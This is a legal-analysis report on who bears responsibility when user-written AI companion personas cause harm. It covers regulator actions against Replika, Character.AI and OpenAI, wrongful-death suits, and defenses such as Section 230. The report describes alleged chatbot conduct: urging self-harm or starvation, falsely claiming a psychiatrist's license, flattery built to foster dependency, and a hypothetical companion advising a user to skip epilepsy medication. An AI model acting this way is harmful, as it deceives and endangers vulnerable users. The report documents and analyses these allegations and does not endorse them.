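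If she published the jealous Daniel on a character platform, her request would no longer explain how he treated the people who chatted with him. Someone who chose "Daniel, boatbuilder" from a menu might never have seen the line about begging. The US rules in the table would still let the platform provide the plea to a verified adult, so the platform would decide whether to label the character as possessive.

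If she runs Daniel on her own laptop and nobody else supplies the service, no operator has to do anything about the plea. Daniel will repeat it every night until she deletes the instruction to make it.

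## What have regulators done to companion companies?

Regulators have mostly pursued companion companies under privacy and consumer laws that predate the products. Italy's data protection authority has fined the maker of Replika. The other main actions are demands for information and lawsuits whose allegations remain unproven. They target companies and a few of their executives, not the people who write characters.

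### Italy and Replika

On February 2, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka, the maker of Replika, to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. This effectively blocked Replika there, because a chatbot can't answer someone without processing what they write. The Garante acted under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

The Garante alleged that Replika had no real way to keep children out. The app asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, and it didn't block users who said they were minors. Some replies were sexually inappropriate for children. The regulator also worried that an app meant to affect people's moods could increase the risks for children and emotionally fragile adults.

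Companies can often justify processing data by saying they need it to deliver the service a customer signed up for. The Garante rejected this justification for children's data, because children can't make a valid contract of that kind under Italian law.

The authority suspended its order in June 2023, subject to conditions, and fined Luka €5 million in April 2025. It found that in February 2023 Luka had not identified a valid legal basis for its uses of personal data, had an inadequate privacy policy and did not check users' ages. It also found that the age checks Luka later added were still deficient. A separate investigation concerned how Luka trained the model behind Replika.

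The Garante imposed the fine for failures in handling data. It didn't find that Replika had made anyone dependent, though people sometimes cite the fine as proof that the app harms its users. Concern about fragile users was one reason for the urgency of the regulator's 2023 order.

Luka had designed most of the persona, but the same failures would have been violations if users had written every word. GDPR exempts what a private person does for purely personal purposes, but the exemption doesn't cover the company that supplies the service. A woman who writes a companion called Daniel may even increase the company's duties, because her description of the partner she wants can reveal her sexual orientation, which GDPR gives extra protection.

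### Demands for information in the US and Australia

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. The FTC used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

The FTC asked the companies how they test for harm to children and teenagers, how they make money from engagement and how they "develop and approve characters". The last question matters for user-built personas because a platform that reviews characters before strangers can use them has more control over them than one that publishes whatever users write. But the FTC was only gathering information, and it didn't say that a company would be less responsible for characters its users wrote.

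Campaigners had already asked the FTC to go further. In January 2025, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project filed a complaint alleging that Luka marketed Replika deceptively and designed it to make users emotionally dependent. In June 2025, a coalition led by the Consumer Federation of America complained about "therapist" characters on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio, where users can create their own chatbots. Anyone can file such a complaint, and the FTC doesn't have to act on it. Luka wasn't among the seven companies the FTC sent orders to that September.

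The FTC's next reported step concerned general assistants. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* relays an Axios report that the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14, 2026. The agency uses these demands to investigate possible violations, so they are more serious than the 2025 orders. Each was reportedly more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. That description doesn't mention romantic companions.

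In October 2025, Australia's eSafety Commissioner sent notices under the Online Safety Act 2021 to the companies behind four specialized companion services: Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI. The companies had to explain how they protected children from sexually explicit conversations and from content encouraging suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. A company that didn't answer risked penalties of up to A$825,000 a day.

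That penalty was for failing to answer the notices, which weren't findings that any chatbot had harmed a child. The commissioner questioned the companies even though all four services let users write at least part of a character. Since March 2026, she has also been able to enforce the industry codes on age checks, so she no longer has to rely on asking companies what they do.

### Kentucky sues Character.AI and its founders

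Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character.AI on January 8, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes it as the first chatbot harm case brought by a state. Coleman sued mainly under Kentucky's Consumer Protection Act, which prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices. Kentucky Lantern's *Kentucky attorney general’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026) reports that he also sued under the state's data protection act and other laws.

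Kentucky Attorney General Coleman's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the company told the public its product was safe while knowing that characters had sexual conversations with minors and encouraged self-harm. It also alleges that the product is defective because the company built it to imitate people and create emotional bonds without adequate safeguards. Coleman is asking for a court order to make the product safer and penalties of up to $2,000 for each willful violation.

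Coleman's office blacked out many examples in the first version and filed an unredacted one in October. In *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*, Horwitz (2026) describes chats from 2025 in which characters allegedly encouraged one user to starve and another to self-harm. Horwitz notes that the circumstances of the chats are unclear. From the quoted replies alone, readers can't tell how much came from the model, the character's description or earlier messages.

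A user's report from March 2025 is better evidence of what Character.AI knew. The user told the company's help center that a chatbot had turned aggressive and urged suicide. The Kentucky Attorney General alleges that the company replied with an automated promise to look into it. If so, a user had warned the company, no matter who wrote the character.

Coleman acknowledges that users write many of the characters, but he argues that harmful replies come from the company's "own system and training" and not from a user's independent expression. He also alleges that the company itself created characters in response to demand and market trends, which would make it a character author as well as an operator.

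He also alleges that Character.AI took data from users' chats to improve its model without proper consent, so that users did unpaid work on the product. On this view, a user who wrote and rated a character helped build the company's service but didn't become responsible for it.

Other states took part in a wider investigation. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the investigation identified "potential" consumer protection and privacy violations, which is weaker than a finding that violations occurred. Forty attorneys general raised these concerns in Character.AI's bankruptcy case on October 14, and Oregon later challenged a plan to auction users' chats, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026).

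### Pennsylvania and a psychiatrist called Emilie

Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026 under its Medical Practice Act, which prohibits people and organizations from presenting themselves as licensed medical professionals when they are not. The state's Department of State asked the Commonwealth Court to order the company to stop the alleged violations.

Pennsylvania has sued Character.AI over chatbots that allegedly claim to be licensed doctors. According to Insurance Journal's *Pennsylvania Sues Character AI, Says Chatbot Poses as Doctors* (2026), a state investigator pretended to be a depressed patient, and a character called Emilie allegedly claimed to hold a psychiatrist's license in both Pennsylvania and the UK. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI* adds that a chatbot gave an invalid Pennsylvania license number. The state can make this argument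 without finding an injured patient, because the alleged violation is the false claim to be a doctor. Engadget's *Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI over chatbots that pretend to be licensed doctors* reports that Texas and other states have also investigated the company over characters posing as mental health professionals.

Who created the characters matters more here than in Kentucky, because Character.AI raised it in its reply. In a statement reported by News From The States, the company described "user-created Characters" as fictional and pointed to disclaimers in every chat that told users to treat everything a character says as fiction and not to rely on characters for professional advice.

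A general warning does little to counter a specific license number that a character gives, particularly for someone who is depressed and looking for help. Character.AI has a better argument based on the wording of the act, since the company never called itself a psychiatrist and a court may hesitate to treat a character's claim as the company's own.

The user who created the character probably didn't write the false claim either. Someone can describe a character as a psychiatrist without giving her a license number, and a language model will readily make one up when a patient asks. The state mentioned that users can create characters that present themselves as professionals, but it sued only the company.

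The same approach would hardly work against Daniel, because his occupation, boat building, doesn't require a medical license. If his author made him a psychiatrist and published him, the platform would face the problem that Character.AI has with Emilie.

### Nine states sue OpenAI

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI over ChatGPT. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (June 1, 2026) accuses the company and Sam Altman of concealing serious risks and deceiving the public. WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses* quotes the state's description of ChatGPT as a tool that "feigns human compassion".

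On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed coordinated suits against OpenAI in their own courts. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states accuse the company of designing ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people trust it and use it more. They also allege that it reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourages users to hurt themselves or others. In *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, says ChatGPT does this while pretending to be a "fake friend".

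OpenAI replied that it has parental controls, break reminders and protections suited to users' ages. It also said it wanted to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

All eight suits rely on state laws against unfair and deceptive practices. Zweifel-Keegan treats Arizona's five counts as a guide to the states that rely on these laws alone. This table's right-hand column covers what would change if the user had written the persona.

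| Arizona's allegation | If the user wrote the persona |
|---|---|
| False statements about safety, suitability for teenagers, human oversight and app store ratings | No change, since OpenAI made the statements |
| Hiding the use of human-like behavior and flattery to foster dependency | Harder to prove for behavior the user requested, but she didn't choose the model's default warmth |
| Offering a dangerous, addictive product without adequate age checks or testing | Little change, though OpenAI could say her instructions caused a particular reply |
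| Offering unlicensed and often inaccurate medical, legal and accounting advice | Could matter if she told the model to play a doctor or lawyer |
| Hiding security failures during the testing of AI systems | No change |

The second allegation is the most relevant to Daniel. His author asked for a human-like partner, so OpenAI could say it hid nothing from her on that point. But she may not know how much of his affection comes from ChatGPT's training, and she can't learn that from a custom instruction.

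Both sides could use existing research. Kirk and colleagues linked a model's warmth to attachment, but they didn't test ChatGPT. OpenAI could cite its own trial with MIT, and Arizona could answer that the trial had no comparison group without a chatbot. Neither trial included children, who are central to the suits.

Some states also made claims under other laws. Arkansas alleges negligence, defective design and violations of its privacy law for children and teenagers. Montana's privacy law restricts design features that significantly prolong a minor's use of a service without consent. Montana can use that rule against a feature that keeps a teenager chatting even if OpenAI described the feature honestly, which makes the rule closer to a companion law than a ban on false advertising is.

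Unlike New York's S9051B, the suits also aim to protect adults. Iowa, for example, seeks higher penalties for harm to older residents.

The states want money, deletion of data and changes to ChatGPT. They also want courts to restrict some of OpenAI's work on advanced AI until the company meets certain conditions. An order to make ChatGPT less agreeable could change Daniel even if the woman who created him liked him as he was. She would have little say, because she isn't a party to any of these cases.

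### Companion laws are missing from the lawsuits

The nine states suing OpenAI had no companion chatbot law in force when they sued, and neither did Kentucky or Pennsylvania. Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska have passed laws on conversational AI, but these don't take effect until 2027. Their attorneys general used consumer law because it already applied, including to conduct from years earlier.

Consumer law also lets a state sue without proving that ChatGPT is a "companion", but the state must prove deception or unfairness. Deception claims depend heavily on what a company promised, so a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less about safety without making its chatbot any safer. Unfairness claims avoid this problem but usually require stronger evidence that the product itself causes harm.

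New York, California and Hawaii have companion laws in force. Governor Hochul wrote to companion companies in November 2025 to tell them that New York's Article 47 had taken effect, but the letter was not an enforcement action. The attorneys general of all three states joined the filing in Character.AI's bankruptcy. The Illinois Attorney General describes that filing in terms of consumer protection and privacy, not companion laws.

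It is unclear whether anyone has sued under SB 243's private right of action. The government lawsuits don't depend on it, and a claim by one user in a California court could attract little attention. The best-known private suits against Character.AI concern events that happened before the law took effect.

A user with a serious injury might have a claim under SB 243 if the operator had no crisis protocol, but she would probably also sue for negligence or a defective product. The law's minimum damages matter most to people whose losses are small or hard to measure, and those people may not think a lawsuit is worth the trouble.

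### Dedicated apps and general assistants

Regulators first concentrated on services that people use mainly for companionship or role-play, but OpenAI now faces more state lawsuits than Character.AI does.

| Action | How users get the persona | Legal basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy against Luka, 2023–2025 | Companion app | EU privacy law | Temporary block and €5 million fine |
| FTC orders, 2025 | Mainly character platforms and general assistants | Power to study an industry | Demand for information |
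| Australian notices, 2025 | Companion apps and character platforms | Online safety law | Demand for information |
| Kentucky against Character.AI, 2026 | Character platform | Consumer and privacy law | Unproven allegations |
| Pennsylvania against Character.AI, 2026 | Character platform | Medical licensing law | Unproven allegations |
| Nine states against OpenAI, 2026 | General assistant | Mainly consumer law | Unproven allegations |

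Regulators pay less attention to romance on ChatGPT than the number of lawsuits suggests. The states are also suing OpenAI over medical advice, violence and computer security, and a state could win on those points without a judge considering a user's romantic relationship with the chatbot. The simulated relationship is much more central to the cases against Luka and Character.AI.

Privacy regulators also acted early against general assistants. The Garante temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023, less than two months after blocking Replika, and later imposed a €15 million fine that OpenAI contested. But those actions concerned personal data and age checks, not companionship.

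Regulators have given smaller companion apps less attention than their designs might justify. Rauh and colleagues documented manipulative features in Linky, Paradot and HiWaifu, but the table lists no action against the companies behind them. Acting against a large company lets a regulator protect more users and collect more money. A large company is also easier to find and sue than a small developer abroad.

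Models on users' own computers are missing altogether, since they have no operator for a regulator to question.

These cases are also unlikely to settle how to divide responsibility between a model's developer and an app's operator. OpenAI fills both roles for ChatGPT, and Kentucky treats Character.AI as filling both. Kentucky didn't sue Google, which licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired its founders in 2024. A Google spokesman told Horwitz that Google had played no role in developing Character.AI's products.

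### Executives but no character authors

The individuals these states have sued ran companies. Kentucky sued Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, alleging that they helped design the model and chose to release it despite knowing the risks. Florida wants to hold Altman personally liable. Both states' arguments depend on the defendants' power over the products.

A character's author has much less power than the platform. Emilie's author could perhaps have rewritten her description, but couldn't retrain the model or add a filter to every conversation on the platform. Suing the author would also do little to protect the public, because another user could publish a similar psychiatrist character the same day. An order against the platform could cover all such characters.

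Authors aren't immune, though, because Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act applies to individuals as well as companies. A person who published a fake doctor to deceive patients would be a more plausible target than someone who wrote a character for fun. Daniel's author would be a poor target even if she published him, but she would have more reason to worry if she also ran the website and charged people to talk to him.

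## Can a company defend itself by saying that the user wrote the character?

A company can use the fact that a user wrote the character to support a recognized legal defense, but that fact isn't a defense in itself. The recognized defenses are that the replies are someone else's content, that they are protected speech, that a chatbot isn't a product, that the user caused or accepted the harm, or that the user agreed to terms that rule out a claim. The user's authorship helps most in arguments about what the user caused and least against claims about the design of the service. Judges have ruled on few of these points, mostly before hearing any evidence. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, reviewed the dockets up to October 25 and found no decision holding a chatbot company liable for a death or injury.

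### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in October 2024, eight months after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She also sued the company's two founders, Google and Google's parent, Alphabet. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she alleged that Sewell began using the app shortly after he turned 14 and that his mental health soon declined severely. He had become attached to a character imitating Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit* (2025) reports her allegation that he died moments after telling the character he would "come home right now". She accused the company of programming its chatbots to pose as "a real person, a licensed psychotherapist, and an adult lover".

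It isn't clear who wrote the Daenerys character. Character.AI let anyone publish one, and the law professor Eric Goldman calls Sewell's version "customized" in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. That could mean that Sewell had edited the character, or only that months of chatting had shaped it.

Judge Anne Conway ruled on the defendants' motion to dismiss in May 2025. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks only whether they could support a claim. Conway removed Alphabet from the case and rejected a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. She let the other claims continue, including defective design, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive practices. On negligence, she reasoned that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and could control that risk.

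Conway pointed to alleged defects in the app, such as a lack of age checks and reporting tools, that did not depend on whether Sewell, a stranger or the company had written Daenerys.

She also let Garcia argue that Google was liable as the maker of a component. Garcia alleged that Google had built the underlying model and substantially participated in integrating it into the app. Goldman fears that this reasoning could make any firm that supplies a model strictly liable for whatever others build with it. This fear is probably overstated, because the usual rule requires either a defective component or substantial participation in integrating it, and a developer that only rents out access to a general model has done much less than Google allegedly did.

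The parties told the court on January 7, 2026 that they had agreed to settle. Garcia dismissed the case on October 15 "with prejudice", which means she can't bring it again. Moen reports that families in Texas, Colorado and New York also settled with the company and ended their suits that month. The terms of Garcia's settlement aren't on the docket.

So no court will decide whether the app was defective, whether it caused Sewell's death, or whether it would have mattered that a user wrote Daenerys. No appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling either. A defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, as FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains. Other judges may follow her reasoning but don't have to.

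### Who supplied the words?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. If a man posts a lie about his neighbor on Facebook, she can sue him but not Meta. The protection does not apply if the service is itself "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the content, as Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) explains.

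User authorship seems most useful to a company under Section 230, because a persona's description is somebody else's content. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court held that the website lost its protection for a questionnaire that made users state preferences about a roommate's sex, sexual orientation and children, but kept it for a blank box in which users could write whatever they liked. A box for describing a character resembles that blank box. If the woman who wrote Daniel had put a lie about her ex-husband into the description, a platform that displayed it would have a strong Section 230 defense.

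But a chatbot answers its user's comments, which Roommates.com didn't do. The user's description of Daniel is 44 words long. If the chatbot sends 50 replies a day, averaging 60 words each, it produces more than a million words in a year, none of which she wrote. The company's best answer is that the model only carries out her instructions, much as a word processor prints what someone types. That comparison works if she tells Daniel to repeat a sentence, but not when the model makes up a new one.

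Brown reports in *Does Section 230 Protect AI* that Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, thinks it doesn't protect AI companies from claims over their chatbots' output. His opinion doesn't bind a court, but there is a practical reason to agree with him. The law professor Eugene Volokh, quoted in Reason, warns that immunity for AI libel would cut off "any recourse for the libeled person, against anyone". Immunity would also leave many people injured by a companion without recourse, since the user who wrote the character's description didn't write the harmful reply.

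The closest ruling is in *Bouck v. Meta*, a lawsuit over Facebook ads that allegedly promoted a penny-stock fraud. In March 2026 the judge rejected Meta's Section 230 defense because Meta's generative AI had allegedly contributed to the ad copy. In a similar case, *Suddeth*, the defense succeeded because the plaintiffs had focused on how Meta's algorithms spread the ads. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, adds that the *Bouck* plaintiffs later lost because federal securities law overrode their claims.

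An advertiser who gives Meta's AI a draft to improve contributes more of the final text than Daniel's author contributes to his replies, so if Meta helped create the ad, OpenAI also helped create Daniel's plea. However, Katten notes that the judge in *Bouck* made no factual findings and that the decision isn't binding. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) says that judges more widely have been reluctant to apply Section 230 to generative AI, at least on motions to dismiss.

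Conway didn't address Section 230 in *Garcia*, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability*. The anonymous website AI Standard of Care, in *Section 230 AI*, reports that Character.AI never raised it and quotes an advocate who took this as a sign that the defense is probably invalid. Character.AI may also have avoided the defense for tactical reasons, since a company that calls the replies someone else's content weakens its claim that they are its own protected expression. Defendants can make both arguments in the alternative, but Crowell's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* raises the possibility that features that add to users' content could lose both protections.

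The defense has also become less useful for ending a case early. In August 2026 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that a company can't immediately appeal when a judge denies it Section 230 immunity. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, criticizes the decision for making small services pay for long lawsuits they might eventually win.

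### Are Daniel's replies speech?

The First Amendment limits private lawsuits as well as statutes, because a court that awards damages for speech is using government power to punish it. There is a narrow exception for incitement, which is speech intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action.

Character Technologies argued that none of the exceptions applied, so every claim had to fail. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* quotes the company's motion, which cited many dismissed cases against media companies, including some over suicides. In one of these, *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeals court rejected a suit by parents whose son had died after listening to Ozzy Osbourne. The precedents are real, but a companion writes to one person and can use what that person has said about themselves, whereas Osbourne sang the same words to every listener.

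The Free Speech Center reports that Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech. But she was "not prepared" to hold, at that stage, that a chatbot's output is speech. Goldman considers this plainly wrong because stringing words together is speech, and he thinks the real question is who the speaker is. He also thinks the company gave up some of its strongest arguments by relying on listeners' rights instead of its own right to publish.

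Goldman has the better argument about the word "speech", but that doesn't mean companies should win every case. A judge can accept that Daniel's replies are speech and still let a jury decide whether OpenAI should have checked a child's age or acted on warnings, because those claims don't depend on disapproving of anything Daniel said. Claims that attack the replies themselves are harder. According to AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, full protection for chatbot output would probably defeat most of these unless a plaintiff could prove incitement.

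If a state tried to ban jealous companions for adults, OpenAI could argue on behalf of the user who wrote Daniel that she has a right to read the fiction she asked for. But if she sued OpenAI, claiming that Daniel had injured her, the company would be in the odd position of using her own right to defeat her claim.

Two cases against Google may add to the law. In June 2026 the family of Jonathan Gavalas, an adult Gemini user who died by suicide, argued that the chatbot's output is "not speech at all", according to MLex's *Google can't hide behind First Amendment in suicide case, US plaintiffs argue* (2026). In July a Delaware judge refused to dismiss a defamation suit over statements by Google's AI tools. In the Delaware Courts opinion, the judge relied on established defamation law and left the new questions about AI for later.

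### Product or service

American courts usually hold the seller of a defective product liable for injuries it causes, even if the seller was careful. Someone injured by a service generally has to prove negligence, meaning that the provider failed to take reasonable care. Courts have traditionally treated physical goods, but not ideas and information, as products.

Conway treated Character.AI as a product for Garcia's claims about flaws in how the company had built the app, but not for her claims about "ideas or expressions within the app". Goldman calls this distinction nonsensical because nobody can describe what is wrong with an app without describing what it does.

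The line between design and expression is blurred but still useful, as Daniel shows. His missing crisis protocol is a defect in the service, while the user's sentence about his cooking is expression. The model's trained tendency to please is harder to classify. It looks like design because it affects every persona the model plays, but users encounter it only through particular words. It would help a plaintiff to show the same tendency across many characters, because the company would then find it hard to blame one user's description.

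A company that proves it sells a service still has to answer negligence claims, and it can also face claims under a statute. Lawyers for a 13-year-old girl sued Google on November 4, 2026, partly under SB 243, California's companion chatbot law. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026) gives her side. She allegedly began using Gemini heavily in December 2025, through the AI Mode of Google's search engine on a school laptop, and was exchanging thousands of messages a month by March. The chatbot allegedly helped her plan her suicide. The girl hadn't looked for a companion, and her lawyers don't describe a persona that anyone had written. If a court decides that a search feature can be a companion chatbot, OpenAI will find it very hard to argue that ChatGPT becomes one only through what users write.

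### Did she cause the harm or accept the risk?

A plaintiff has to prove that the defendant's conduct caused her injury. The defendant can argue that the injury would have happened anyway, that she used the product in a way nobody could foresee, or that she knew about the danger and accepted it. Many states also reduce damages by the plaintiff's share of the fault. If a California jury sets her losses at $1 million and finds her 30% responsible, she receives $700,000. In Florida, a plaintiff who is more than 50% at fault generally receives nothing.

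OpenAI used several of these arguments in *Raine*, a suit by the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times and that he had shown serious risk factors for years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It also blamed his misuse of the product. A long history of suicidal thoughts makes it harder to prove what caused a death, but it doesn't settle whether the chatbot made things worse. The referrals may also suggest that the company's software had detected the danger and continued the conversation anyway.

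*Raine* is one of a dozen cases against OpenAI that California's courts have coordinated in San Francisco. A motion quoted in the Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes eight of them. Five concern deaths, of people aged 16 to 48, and only two concern minors, so most of these plaintiffs can't rely on a child's inability to judge risk. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that lawyers filed four more suits in October and expect them to join the group.

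The suit over Gavalas's death comes closest to a dispute about who wrote the persona. His family alleges that Gemini adopted one he never requested, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*. Google replied that the conversations were part of a long fantasy role-play, as Enterprise AI World's *Google Gemini Faces First Wrongful Death Lawsuit* reports. Both could be partly right, because a character can emerge over many chats without anyone writing a description, as Lee and colleagues' interviews with ChatGPT users showed. Even if Gavalas did start a role-play, he didn't necessarily accept everything the model later added to it.

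A user can't accept a risk for somebody else. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a federal suit against OpenAI over a murder-suicide while a related state case went ahead. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, he thought the cases might turn out differently, partly because a company may know more about the risk of self-harm than about the risk to others. He didn't decide whether OpenAI was liable.

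Since January 2026, California has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation or argue that others were at fault. In California, OpenAI can therefore argue that Daniel's author asked for the behavior, but not that Daniel acted on his own.

### What the terms can exclude

Courts often enforce clauses in which adults give up claims for ordinary carelessness. They are much less willing to enforce clauses that excuse fraud, deliberate harm or gross negligence, and a minor can usually cancel a contract. Under the general American rule, a seller can't use a disclaimer to defeat a product liability claim for physical injury. A company that proves its chatbot is a service may therefore avoid strict liability and also get more protection from its terms.

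A clause that holds the user responsible for "output" can help a company regardless of who wrote a reply. If the user who wrote Daniel agreed to OpenAI's $100 cap on damages, OpenAI would rely on the cap rather than on her description of him.

New York will void some of these clauses from January 1, 2027. Section 1802(3) of the New York State Senate's S9051B covers terms that waive, prevent or burden the enforcement of liability for violating the act, and terms that shift that liability to any person in exchange for access to the operator's products or services. It expressly includes standard terms that a customer can only accept or refuse.

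Suppose a platform lets a 15-year-old chat with Daniel, a character that a user wrote, without an adequate age check. Even if the platform's terms require that user to cover any penalty the character causes, New York's attorney general can still collect from the platform, and the platform can't use the clause to recover the money from the user.

The rule wouldn't help a verified adult much. S9051B lets operators provide the restricted features to her, so Daniel's behavior wouldn't violate the act and the rule wouldn't void the operator's clause. The act also gives individuals no right to sue, although the attorney general can seek damages and restitution. And the rule may not cover a contract in which a companion app makes its model supplier bear the cost, because the supplier isn't accepting liability in exchange for using the app.

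Companies also use their terms to sue users. In July 2026 xAI sued a user in South Carolina, alleging that he had made child sexual abuse material with Grok. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, points out that xAI was also facing suits that blamed the company for what Grok generates. A user can be responsible for requesting illegal material even if the company is also responsible for building a system that supplies it.

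### Daniel and the skipped dose

Suppose the user who wrote Daniel has added the lines that make him jealous and tell him to beg her to stay. She takes epilepsy medicine that makes her drowsy by ten. One night Daniel begs her to stay up and suggests that she skip a dose. She skips it, has a seizure and breaks her wrist.

She asked for the begging, but not for medical advice. An expert could test whether her request produced the advice by giving the same model the same conversation many times, with and without the added lines. If Daniel suggested skipping the dose in 30 of 100 runs with the lines and 26 of 100 without, the lines would explain little, and the difference could be chance. If the figures were 30 and 1, OpenAI would have a much better case that she caused the advice. The test requires the original model, hidden instructions and memory, which the company controls and may since have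 replaced.

Even a strong result for OpenAI wouldn't end the case. The company gives users a box for describing how ChatGPT should behave, and a clingy lover is one of the more predictable characters for them to describe. The user's request for that character could reduce her damages without making the company's failure to block dangerous medical advice reasonable.

Now suppose she has published the jealous Daniel on a character platform and a stranger with epilepsy is injured in the same way.

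| Defense | Daniel kept private | Daniel published, with a stranger injured |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else's content | Weak, because the model wrote the advice | Strong for displaying the description, weak for the advice |
| Protected speech | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Service, not product | Who wrote him makes little difference | Same |
| User caused or accepted the harm | Best chance, if the test shows that her lines produced the advice | Weaker, since the stranger didn't write the lines and may never have seen them |
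| Terms exclude liability | May limit a negligence claim | Same, if the stranger accepted the terms |

The platform might then blame the character's author. Section 230 wouldn't protect her own words, but to win, the stranger would have to show that she owed him a duty of care and could foresee that a line about begging would lead to advice about medicine. A court would probably treat two sentences of romantic fiction as protected speech. She would face a greater risk of liability if she had written, "Tell people to stop taking their pills," because the harmful advice would be in her description.

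### Changing the rules in Congress

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed a federal law, the AI LEAD Act, in September 2025. As introduced, it would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers for defective design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product or selling an unreasonably dangerous product. A deployer (whoever puts the system to use) could be liable as a developer if it substantially modified or intentionally misused the system. The bill would also restrict contract terms that waive rights or unreasonably limit liability, and it would let states keep stronger protections.

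Writing Daniel in the box provided for it seems unlikely to count as a substantial modification, but retraining an open model to remove its safeguards and then offering it to strangers might. The bill would shift responsibility according to how much someone changed the system, which is a better test than whether the user wrote a character. The parties could still argue about causation, and Congress has not passed the bill.

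By contrast, the White House has proposed a framework that asks Congress to override state AI laws and recommends that states not hold developers liable for "third parties' unlawful use of their models", according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability*. Most user-built romance is lawful, so that recommendation wouldn't protect OpenAI from Daniel's author in the example above. It could help a developer whose model someone else had turned into an illegal service.

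A president can't cancel state laws by executive order. President Trump's order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and it exempted child safety laws from the override it asked his advisers to draft for Congress. Congress can override state law, but the effect would depend heavily on the wording. A ban on state "AI laws" might remove SB 243 and leave ordinary negligence claims alone. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators were considering an override in September, together with a duty to prevent catastrophic risks, but had not published any text. If the override covered companion laws, that duty would be a poor replacement for a crisis protocol.

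### Free-speech challenges to the laws

Companies can also ask courts to block a state law before it takes effect. The most useful recent comparison is a challenge to California's restrictions on personalized social media feeds for minors. TikTok, Meta and Google argued that the restrictions violated their own and their users' free speech. In *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, Davila (2026) refused in August to block the restrictions because the companies hadn't shown that they were likely to win.

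That ruling gives states limited help, because a chatbot produces its own sentences rather than selecting other people's posts as a feed does, and a judge could find more expression in those sentences. Some companion laws are also easier to defend than others. Courts are fairly lenient toward laws that require businesses to state plain facts, which favors rules on AI notices and published crisis protocols. New York's restriction on a chatbot's "personal opinions" singles out a kind of content, and if the replies are protected speech, the state would probably have to show that nothing less restrictive would work.

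New York's legislators wrote S9051B so that if a court strikes down one provision, the others stay in force. Operators could therefore win the right to let the character Daniel share opinions with teenagers, but still be unable to make the user who wrote him pay for the operators' violations.

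## What happens to a persona when the service changes, closes or is sold?

A user can usually keep the text of a persona but not the model that generated its replies. The user who created Daniel can paste his description anywhere, and ChatGPT lets her download her old chats. OpenAI keeps the trained model, the hidden instructions and the software that picks which memories to add to each reply.

| Part of Daniel | Can she keep it? | What happens to it elsewhere |
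|---|---|---|
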